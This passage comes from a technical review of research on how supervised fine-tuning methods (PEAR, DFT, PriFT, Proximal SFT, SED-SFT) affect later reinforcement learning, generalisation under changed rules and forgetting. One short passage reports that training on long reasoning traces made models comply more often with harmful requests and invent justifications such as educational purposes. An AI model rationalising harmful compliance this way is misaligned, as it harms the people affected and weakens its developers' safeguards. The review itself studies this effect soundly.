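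Most of the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of 80 puzzles. On a test of that size, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. PEAR beats ordinary SFT by more than that, but it beats SFT with a KL penalty by only about two points. The KL penalty needed careful tuning, however. Raising its coefficient from 0.03 to 0.3 reduced the final score to 22.5%, and raising it to 1.0 reduced the score to 8.8%.

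Block size also affected the result. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, PEAR reached 45.0% with token weights, 57.5% with sequence weights, 60.0% with blocks of four and 68.8% with blocks of eight. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocks as a compromise between detail and noise, although most of their main results use token weights.

They also report that pass@k at a large k did not always rank the starting models correctly, which would count against the predictor that Kang and colleagues recommend. Their table gives pass@128 before reinforcement learning for nine of the smaller models. The rank correlation between pass@128 and final pass@1 is −0.47, so models with a higher pass@128 tended to have a lower final pass@1.

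Some of these measurements look unreliable, though. The model from ordinary SFT has a pass@8 of 27.5% but a pass@128 of 20.0%, and extra attempts cannot make a model less likely to solve a puzzle. The correlation is 0.74 among the six models other than ordinary SFT and PEAR. Six models are too few to show that pass@k is a good predictor, but the experiment is only weak evidence that it isn't.

PEAR's advantage held when the researchers used one collection of puzzles for SFT and another for reinforcement learning and testing. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 8.0% without SFT, 49.5% after ordinary SFT and 59.8% after PEAR. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 15.0%, 53.3% and 61.7% in the same three conditions.

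PEAR needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers may not have if the demonstrations come from people or a closed model. Zhang and colleagues tried using other models' probabilities instead. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, all of these substitutes beat ordinary SFT, and using Qwen3-32B's probabilities matched using the teacher's own on pass@1. However, the substitute models belonged to the same family as the teacher.

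### Mathematics and the largest gain

For mathematics, Qwen3-8B wrote 100,000 correct solutions to 33,400 problems. Reinforcement learning then used a separate set of problems. These are averages over five benchmarks after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pass@1, ordinary SFT | Pass@1, PEAR | Pass@8, ordinary SFT | Pass@8, PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28% | 33% | 51% | 55% |
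| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 39% | 32% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% | 59% | 64% |

PEAR helped every model, but gains of 4 to 6 points may not be much larger than the variation between runs. A rough idea of that variation comes from a control experiment that weighted each token by its own clipped ratio. This ratio stays between 0.92 and 1.35, so the control should have behaved much like ordinary SFT. Yet it finished 5 points below ordinary SFT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 6 points below on Qwen3-8B-Base. Either small changes in weighting have surprisingly large effects, or training runs differ by several points for other reasons. The larger Qwen3 model also scored below the smaller one with both methods, which suggests the settings did not suit it.

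The 25-point gain on DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B needs a different explanation. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on answers from R1, so it could already reason at length and should have had a large head start. After ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning, however, it scored only half as much as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did after the same two stages. On MATH-500, it scored 36%, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

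Ordinary SFT on Qwen3-8B's solutions therefore seems to have destroyed much of what the distilled model had learned. Zhang and colleagues attribute PEAR's large gain to the wide mismatch between this model and the teacher, which is compatible with such damage. But they don't report the model's score before their own training, so their results show that PEAR did much less harm than ordinary SFT, but not that it improved the model. The fair baseline would be reinforcement learning on the distilled model with no further SFT.

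PEAR changed the weights more than ordinary SFT did during the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning then changed them less. PEAR therefore did not work by keeping the model close to its starting point.

### Weighting by the model's own probability

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which is simpler than PEAR and needs no information about the teacher. DFT multiplies each token's loss by p, the model's current probability for that token, which cancels the implied reward of 1/π in ordinary SFT. The gradient on the token's raw score becomes p(1 − p), as in LUFFY without its correction, so the model learns very little from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

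The results straight after training were impressive. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3 before training, 23.6 after ordinary SFT and 37.2 after DFT.

Three other groups have since run reinforcement learning from DFT models. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, used two instruction-tuned models, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The benchmarks differ between groups, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

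| Model | SFT, before RL | SFT, after RL | DFT, before RL | DFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.8 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.2 | 42.7 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.3 | 35.7 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 45.8 | 35.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.1 | 48.3 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

Models trained with DFT gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained with ordinary SFT in all six cases. The DFT models scored higher in four cases before reinforcement learning, but in only one afterwards. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, DFT followed by reinforcement learning even scored below reinforcement learning with no SFT, which reached 43.4 on Qwen3-4B and 46.6 on Qwen3-8B. Three groups found this pattern independently, which makes it some of the clearest evidence that a model with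 a better score after supervised training can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. A token that starts with a high probability gets a large weight, which raises its probability and, in turn, its weight. They tracked the probabilities of tokens from held-out medical answers during DFT. The probabilities of the initially most likely tokens rose close to one, while those of the least likely fell towards zero, even though these tokens were part of correct answers.

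PriFT instead takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model saved before SFT. The simplest version multiplies each token's loss by that copy's probability, so it differs from DFT only in which model supplies the probability. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the two methods scored almost the same before reinforcement learning (36.7 for PriFT and 36.4 for DFT), but afterwards PriFT scored 46.2 and DFT 39.6. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both started at 31.4 and PriFT finished 3.4 points ahead.

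Pass@16 differed between these starting models but did not fully predict their ranking after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it was 63.8% with PriFT, 57.4% with DFT and 55.0% with ordinary SFT, yet the SFT model finished ahead of the DFT model.

A second version of PriFT selects tokens by rank, because selecting by raw probability favours easy words and punctuation. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the demonstrated one, including the demonstrated token itself, and trains on that token only if the total is at least 0.5. Suppose the frozen model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the demonstration contains the second, the total is 0.6 and PriFT trains on it at full weight. If it contains the third, the total is 0.3 and PriFT skips it. This version had the best final pass@1 on both models, at 39.0 and 47.7.

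### Limiting updates and protecting variety

Proximal SFT changes how far a token's probability can move at a time. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, adapt the clipping in PPO and maximise

min(ρ, 1 + ε), with ε = 0.28,

where ρ is the demonstrated token's probability divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once ρ exceeds 1.28, the token has no gradient until training replaces the copy, which happens every few updates. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise to about 0.013 before its gradient stops, and needs about 16 such rounds to reach 0.5. The method slows the learning of unlikely tokens without giving up on them. The tokens it clipped most often included "wait" and "alternatively", which typically begin a check or a new approach.

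In the developers' tests, Proximal SFT was slightly behind ordinary SFT on mathematics before reinforcement learning and slightly ahead after it. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Proximal SFT averaged 47.0 against 48.0 for ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning, and 53.3 against 52.4 after. Its lead outside mathematics after reinforcement learning was larger, at 64.1 against 59.9. About two-thirds of that lead came from one instruction-following test, where ordinary SFT had lowered the score by 20 points and reinforcement learning had not restored it.

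Liu and colleagues found no clear advantage in mathematics. Proximal SFT finished at 45.9 on Qwen3-4B and 47.8 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 45.8 and 48.3 for ordinary SFT. They used only 3,000 demonstrations, and Proximal SFT left the larger model's score almost unchanged. With so little data, the limit on updates may have kept the model from learning much.

GEM and SED-SFT aim to preserve alternatives to the demonstrated token, which ordinary SFT can eliminate. GEM, from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), replaces the ordinary SFT loss with reverse KL and an entropy bonus. The paper reports more varied answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and gains of 5 points in chat and 8 in programming when the model could sample repeatedly.

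Chen and colleagues argue that variety is useful only where an answer can reasonably continue in several ways, which excludes places like the second half of a fixed phrase. SED-SFT therefore changes the loss only where the model's two most likely tokens have a low combined probability, which in their main setting is about 30% of positions. There it adds (p − ½)², where p is the probability the model gives the demonstration's token. The combined loss, −log p + (p − ½)², keeps falling until p reaches 1, although they describe the added term as pushing p towards 0.5. Above 0.5, the term only weakens the pressure to raise p, by 72% at p = 0.9.

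These are their averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| SFT loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, before RL | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 37.7 |

SED-SFT started slightly below ordinary SFT and finished above it. GEM's answers were also more varied than those from ordinary SFT, but it finished lower on both models, so variety alone was not enough to make a better starting point for reinforcement learning. SED-SFT's advantage also depends on its settings. On the Llama model, five other combinations finished between 34.2 and 36.9, and two of them were worse than ordinary SFT.

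A group that did not develop DFT, Proximal SFT or GEM has now tested all three followed by reinforcement learning, and none consistently beat ordinary SFT in those tests. The favourable results for PEAR, PriFT and SED-SFT come from their own developers. Zhang and colleagues report that PEAR beat DFT and Proximal SFT after reinforcement learning, but PEAR, PriFT and SED-SFT still need to be compared on the same models and data.

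### Letting the model write the demonstrations

Developers can remove the mismatch directly by sampling several of the model's own answers to each problem and fine-tuning it on the correct ones. FactAgent's developers did this with 600 of their agent's episodes. A related approach is to train an agent on critiques of its own actions.

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, prove that such demonstrations are as close to the model as correct ones can be. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly with probability Z. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. That divergence is

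−log Z.

The KL divergence between the model's distribution restricted to correct answers and its original distribution is 0.69 nats when the model succeeds half the time and 6.9 nats when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers draws from exactly this restricted distribution, but takes 1/Z attempts per demonstration on average, where Z is the model's success rate. If the model never succeeds, this method yields no demonstrations.

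Even when it does succeed, its own answers teach little that reinforcement learning would not. For a single problem, the first SFT update on correct answers follows

average over the model's correct answers of ∇ log π(y) = ∇Z / Z.

Let Z be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers follows ∇Z/Z, which points in the same direction as ∇Z, the gradient that plain reinforcement learning follows with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Dividing by Z gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, if every problem contributes equally. Self-generated demonstrations can therefore make a format more reliable but can't supply a method that the model never uses, as the results for tool-using agents suggested. The short traces in Kang and colleagues' study may have had a similar limit.

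The usefulness of demonstrations probably depends on how the teacher model learned to write them, as well as on how closely it is related to the student. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) compared traces for preparing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for reinforcement learning. Traces from a teacher trained from that same model worked better than edited traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But traces from another copy, which had learned to solve problems through ordinary reinforcement learning, worked much worse, even though both teachers started from the same weights as the student.

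One compromise is to use a teacher's demonstrations only where the model fails. *ReToolSQL* (2026) does this for a model that turns questions into database queries. Where the model succeeds, its own correct traces become the demonstrations. Where all 16 attempts fail, a teacher gets the reference query as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it, and a filter removes traces that reveal the hint. Some of these problems may need only more samples, because a model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

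Karan and colleagues instead rewrite expert traces. Starting from the expert's solution, they propose changes and accept or reject each one based partly on the probability the model assigns to the result. They keep only versions that still lead to the right answer or contain the same facts. They prove that no step moves the distribution of traces further from the model. A rewritten trace can therefore contain an idea the model would not have produced, in wording closer to its own.

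A model can also learn from a copy of itself that has a demonstration in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on a tool-use task. Training the model to imitate the copy's saved answers worked better than ordinary SFT. Having the model write its own answers without the demonstration, and using the copy to correct them token by token, worked consistently better still.

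## Generalisation to changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

Training a model to imitate answers it didn't write can also weaken abilities that the training task doesn't test. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in a card game and a navigation task by training models under one rule, stating a different rule in the prompt, and seeing whether the models followed it. Nearly all the reinforcement learning in the paper started from a supervised model, and how much SFT that model had received affected the result. The paper's title, which has become a popular summary of how the two methods differ, leaves this out.

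### One hand under two rules

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always states the current rule. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give the example of an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, one solution is

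(10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24.

Under the new rule that formula gives 33, and a correct solution is

(6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24.

The new rule therefore tests whether the model can both read the rule and calculate with card values above 10, which did not appear in its training.

In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real city routes. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as northwest, but in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test it must choose from left, right, slightly left and slightly right. Both tasks have a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues also tested the image versions with the same rules but different pictures, changing black cards to red ones and New York to cities around the world.

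Llama-3.2-Vision-11B first received some SFT. Training then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. A program flagged wrong answers to the model, which could then try again.

| OOD test | Measure | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | Hands solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | Hands solved | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
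| New directions, text | Correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images | Correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards, images | Hands solved | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities, images | Routes completed | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More SFT lowered all six scores and reinforcement learning raised them, but by very different amounts. Under the new card values, the model still failed about 85% of hands after reinforcement learning. The test in new cities had only 18 routes, so the decline after SFT amounts to one route and the gain from reinforcement learning to 11. Scores for correct steps are also higher than scores for complete routes would be. At 45% per step, a model would finish a ten-step route about once in 3,000 attempts.

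In the card game, with equal compute, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new card values by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.5 points when it had one. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples of mistakes and corrections, and it still lost OOD performance. They concluded that the fault lies in SFT itself and not in its data. But those examples all used the same card values, so the model could still fit them without reading the rule.

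### Two starts from which reinforcement learning failed

Chu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the text card game without SFT, and every run failed. The base model wrote long, unstructured responses. In one published example, it began writing a Python program to search for a solution and ran out of space. The scoring program could not find a formula in these responses, so it had nothing to reward. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly converged without SFT, and in one run the reward rose but the success rate did not.

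Chu and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the R1-Zero result, which came from a different base model. Reinforcement learning may also need only a little SFT beforehand. In a later study of the same game, described below, ten steps of SFT were enough to get it started.

The second failure came from too much SFT. On the navigation task with images, Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a heavily overfitted checkpoint that chose the correct action in less than 1% of steps under the new directions. Reinforcement learning did not restore its OOD performance. In one example, the model was instructed to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt allowed only relative turns such as "right". The model answered "northwest", as it had learned to do in SFT.

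The reward probably could not correct this habit. Reinforcement learning used the training rule, under which "northwest" is the right answer, so a model that ignored the rule lost no reward. Any improvement under the new rule had to be a side effect of training on the old one. In the successful run on the same task, the starting model still chose correctly in 36% of steps under the new rule, so reinforcement learning could preserve and build on that ability.

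### An early peak that the loss did not reveal

Jin and colleagues tracked the OOD performance of Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B throughout SFT. They used both of Chu and colleagues' tasks in text form and added a third, in which the model learned to find the rank of a matrix and then had to compute determinants.

In the card game, Llama's OOD accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800. Accuracy then declined while the training loss and the loss on held-out hands under the training rule were still falling, so the models were not overfitting by the usual definition. Held-out SFT loss helped to predict final scores in the study by Kang and colleagues, but it would not have revealed the decline here because the held-out hands used only the training rule.

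Even the loss on correct answers under the new rule was a misleading guide to accuracy. Between checkpoints 30 and 100, the loss rose from 0.43 to 0.72, but Llama's accuracy under that rule also rose, from 10.3% to 17.1%. Jin and colleagues explain that the model converted face cards wrongly more often, which added heavily to the loss, but was more likely to find a formula when it converted them correctly.

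They then ran PPO from checkpoints throughout SFT. For Llama, reinforcement learning restored some of the lost OOD performance when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but slightly reduced accuracy under the training rule. Starting from earlier or later checkpoints did not help, and reinforcement learning never raised OOD performance above its peak during SFT. In all three tasks and for both models, some SFT checkpoint outperformed the final model after reinforcement learning.

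That comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning. The peak is the best of many checkpoints, chosen by its score on the OOD test, so its score is partly luck. The test had 234 hands, so a score of 16% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Llama's accuracy moved between 13% and 17% from checkpoint 60 to checkpoint 130, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. There is good evidence that OOD performance fell while the loss improved, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can never pass the peak.

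### Advantages and rotated weights

Jin and colleagues offer separate explanations for the loss and for the limits on recovery. They explain the limits through PPO's advantages. PPO learns best from a balance of successes and failures, and the useful checkpoints solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Earlier checkpoints failed too often to provide that balance, and later ones succeeded too often. The useful checkpoints' advantages were also spread fairly evenly.

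This explains why PPO might learn slowly from some checkpoints, but not why learning under the training rule should restore performance under another. Jin and colleagues suggest that the reward corrects a fault in SFT, which penalises valid formulas that differ from the demonstration. In the hand above, for example, (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) is as correct as the version with division. Rewarding both may keep the model's arithmetic flexible, but Jin and colleagues did not test this separately.

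Their second explanation concerns the weights. Any weight matrix W can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are directions, called singular vectors, and the diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, which set how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each direction. Fine-tuning hardly changed the singular values but rotated the vectors. When Jin and colleagues put back the singular values from an earlier checkpoint, performance barely changed. When they put back the vectors, it changed a lot.

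Much of this result follows from the mathematics. If the singular values have hardly changed, restoring all the old vectors almost restores the old matrix, so the old behaviour should return. Restoring only some of the vectors is more informative. For Llama, restoring the vectors in the first ten and last five layers recovered OOD performance, but Qwen was much less sensitive. The researchers also compared how far SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning had rotated one matrix from the base model, and the two patterns overlapped. The analysis shows where the change is stored, but not yet why SFT loses OOD performance or how reinforcement learning restores it.

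### Varied rules and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the problem is the data, because the rule never changed during SFT in the original experiments and the model could treat it as fixed text and ignore it. To test this, they gave models a prompt with a new rule but scored the answers by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 68% of hands in this test, almost the same as its 71% under the training rule, so it was ignoring the rule in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 1%, so the explanation does not fit that model in the card game. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both models behaved as Llama did in the card game.

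Lin and colleagues then changed the demonstrations in two ways. One set used many different values for face cards, which the prompt stated each time. Another included worked reasoning instead of only the answer. The table gives the share of hands solved when face cards are worth 10, as in the original training, 5, or 11 to 13:

| Training | Qwen, 10 | Qwen, 5 | Qwen, 11–13 | Llama, 10 | Llama, 5 | Llama, 11–13 |
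|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61% | 23% | 6% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78% | 71% | 7% | 82% | 64% | 6% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 96% | 93% | 89% | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Ten steps of SFT, then RL | 93% | 80% | 80% | 92% | 87% | 76% |

Training on varied rules taught the models to use the rule in the prompt, which was enough when face cards were worth 5. It barely helped under the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, because the models still could not calculate with the larger numbers. Demonstrations with worked reasoning solved both problems in the card game, even when they all used a single rule. On Sokoban, worked reasoning was not enough. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with arbitrary symbols, Qwen's success rate was 22% with worked reasoning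 alone, compared with 100% when they also varied the names in training.

SFT therefore matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of these tests, with two qualifications. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same task, so the SFT models were learning from what reinforcement learning had already found. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score over tests that included the OOD ones, which favours any method whose OOD performance peaks early and then declines. A developer who doesn't know which rule will change could not choose checkpoints this way.

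### When longer training helped

Jin and colleagues found an early peak followed by a decline, but Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, scores outside mathematics dipped, recovered and in most cases ended above the base model's.

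The recovery depended on the demonstrations. These are Qwen3-14B's scores after eight epochs on different datasets of about 20,000 examples:

| SFT data | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
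| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long traces for the Countdown numbers game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The short human solutions produced little or no recovery. Recovery also depended on the model, as Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse even with the long traces. The last row is closest to Chu and colleagues' experiment because Countdown is also an arithmetic game. SFT on Countdown alone improved performance in programming and science when the demonstrations contained long reasoning.

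Ren and colleagues saw clear overfitting only when they trained for 16 epochs with a learning rate that was twice as high as usual and never decreased. Scores then fell in most subjects, including mathematics. Answers had become shorter as performance recovered, but they now grew longer again.

However, the long traces also made all three main models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the increase was much larger than with the same solutions without the reasoning. The models often generated justifications for answering, for example that a request was for educational purposes.

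Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. They found that SFT scored higher on the five reasoning benchmarks, but warn that the two methods did not use equal compute. They did not run reinforcement learning after SFT, so a recovered OOD score does not show that the model has become a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Data explains most of the conflict

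Training length alone cannot explain the conflict, since more SFT lowered OOD performance in the card game but raised it in Ren and colleagues' study. A difference between models is also unlikely to be the main reason, because Lin and colleagues used different models from Chu and colleagues and SFT on bare answers still failed under the new card values.

The data is the best explanation, because Lin and colleagues changed it within the same game and raised the score under the new values from 0–6% to 86%. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also reports that the source of SFT data is critical and that SFT generalises much better when it uses as many correct answers as reinforcement learning does.

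The harm a narrow habit does depends on the type of test. In the card game and the navigation task, an answer that was right in training becomes wrong under the new rule, so a model that has stopped reading the rule fails almost completely. Mathematics traces do not conflict with programming problems in this way, and habits such as checking a result are useful in both.

Longer training probably strengthens whatever the demonstrations teach. Demonstrations that give only answers under one rule teach a shortcut, while those with long reasoning teach a method the model can use elsewhere. Researchers could test this by continuing SFT on worked reasoning under a single card rule for many more epochs. If out-of-distribution performance eventually collapses, worked reasoning only delays the loss of generalisation.

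### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Besides failing to follow a new rule, a model can lose skills it had before fine-tuning, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured it by training instruction-tuned models on one task and testing them on others. SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement:

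| Model and training task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
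| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues removed the differences between GRPO and SFT one at a time to see which one limited forgetting. Removing the KL penalty left forgetting about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare rewards within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. The remaining explanation is that the model learns from its own current answers.

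Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. They compared two methods that learn from the model's own answers with two that learn from fixed ones. In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, but models trained on their own answers forgot less.

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whichever method is used. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task. They tested it first on a small image classifier that learned to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58%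 for measures of how much the weights had changed. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

When a task has many correct answers, the two methods can move a model by different amounts. Suppose the classifier is given an even digit and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the label 4, 0.2 to the label 8, and the remaining 0.4 to odd labels. Reinforcement learning raises the probabilities of both correct labels in proportion, to 0.67 and 0.33. The model is then always right, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.51 nats. SFT on demonstrations that always use the label 8 also makes the model always right, but the divergence is 1.61 nats.

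Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct policy closest to its starting point. The proof, like the example, measures closeness with KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well as the best predictor, KL(π₀ ‖ π). When they trained the classifier with SFT on labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT therefore does not have to cause more forgetting if its demonstrations are close enough to what the model already produces.

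Chen and colleagues found that the relation did not always hold in their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on a new task would damage old skills.

Models can also forget a lot when the fine-tuning data is close to their own initial output. Chen and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned models on correct answers that the models had written before training. Forgetting was mild or absent when the models wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. A likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample pushes the model towards those particular answers, even if they were typical of it at first.

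### What an overfitted start limits

Both studies of forgetting started SFT and reinforcement learning from the same model. When reinforcement learning instead follows SFT, it tends to stay close to the supervised model, including in what that model has already forgotten. However, Jin and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can still reverse some of this forgetting.

The evidence supports only a narrow claim, that SFT on demonstrations with one fixed rule can weaken a model's response to other rules so far that reinforcement learning under the same fixed rule no longer restores it. Chu and colleagues showed this from one checkpoint on one task, and Jin and colleagues found a similar limit in the card game for both of their models. Neither study gives a number of epochs or a loss at which other developers should stop SFT. Developers would need to test the model under changed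 rules to detect the damage, because held-out loss can fall and reward can rise despite it. The reward rose, for example, for the agent that copied an expert and improved only on its training tasks.

These results do not show that the supervised model has permanently lost the ability. None of these studies included reinforcement learning with several rules, starting from the overfitted checkpoint. Such training would reward the model for reading the prompt, though it would be slow at first because correct steps under the new directions would be rare. If it restored OOD performance, the original failure would have come mainly from a reward that never tested the ability. If performance stayed low even with enough rollouts to produce regular successes, the damage from SFT would be harder to reverse than the present results can show.
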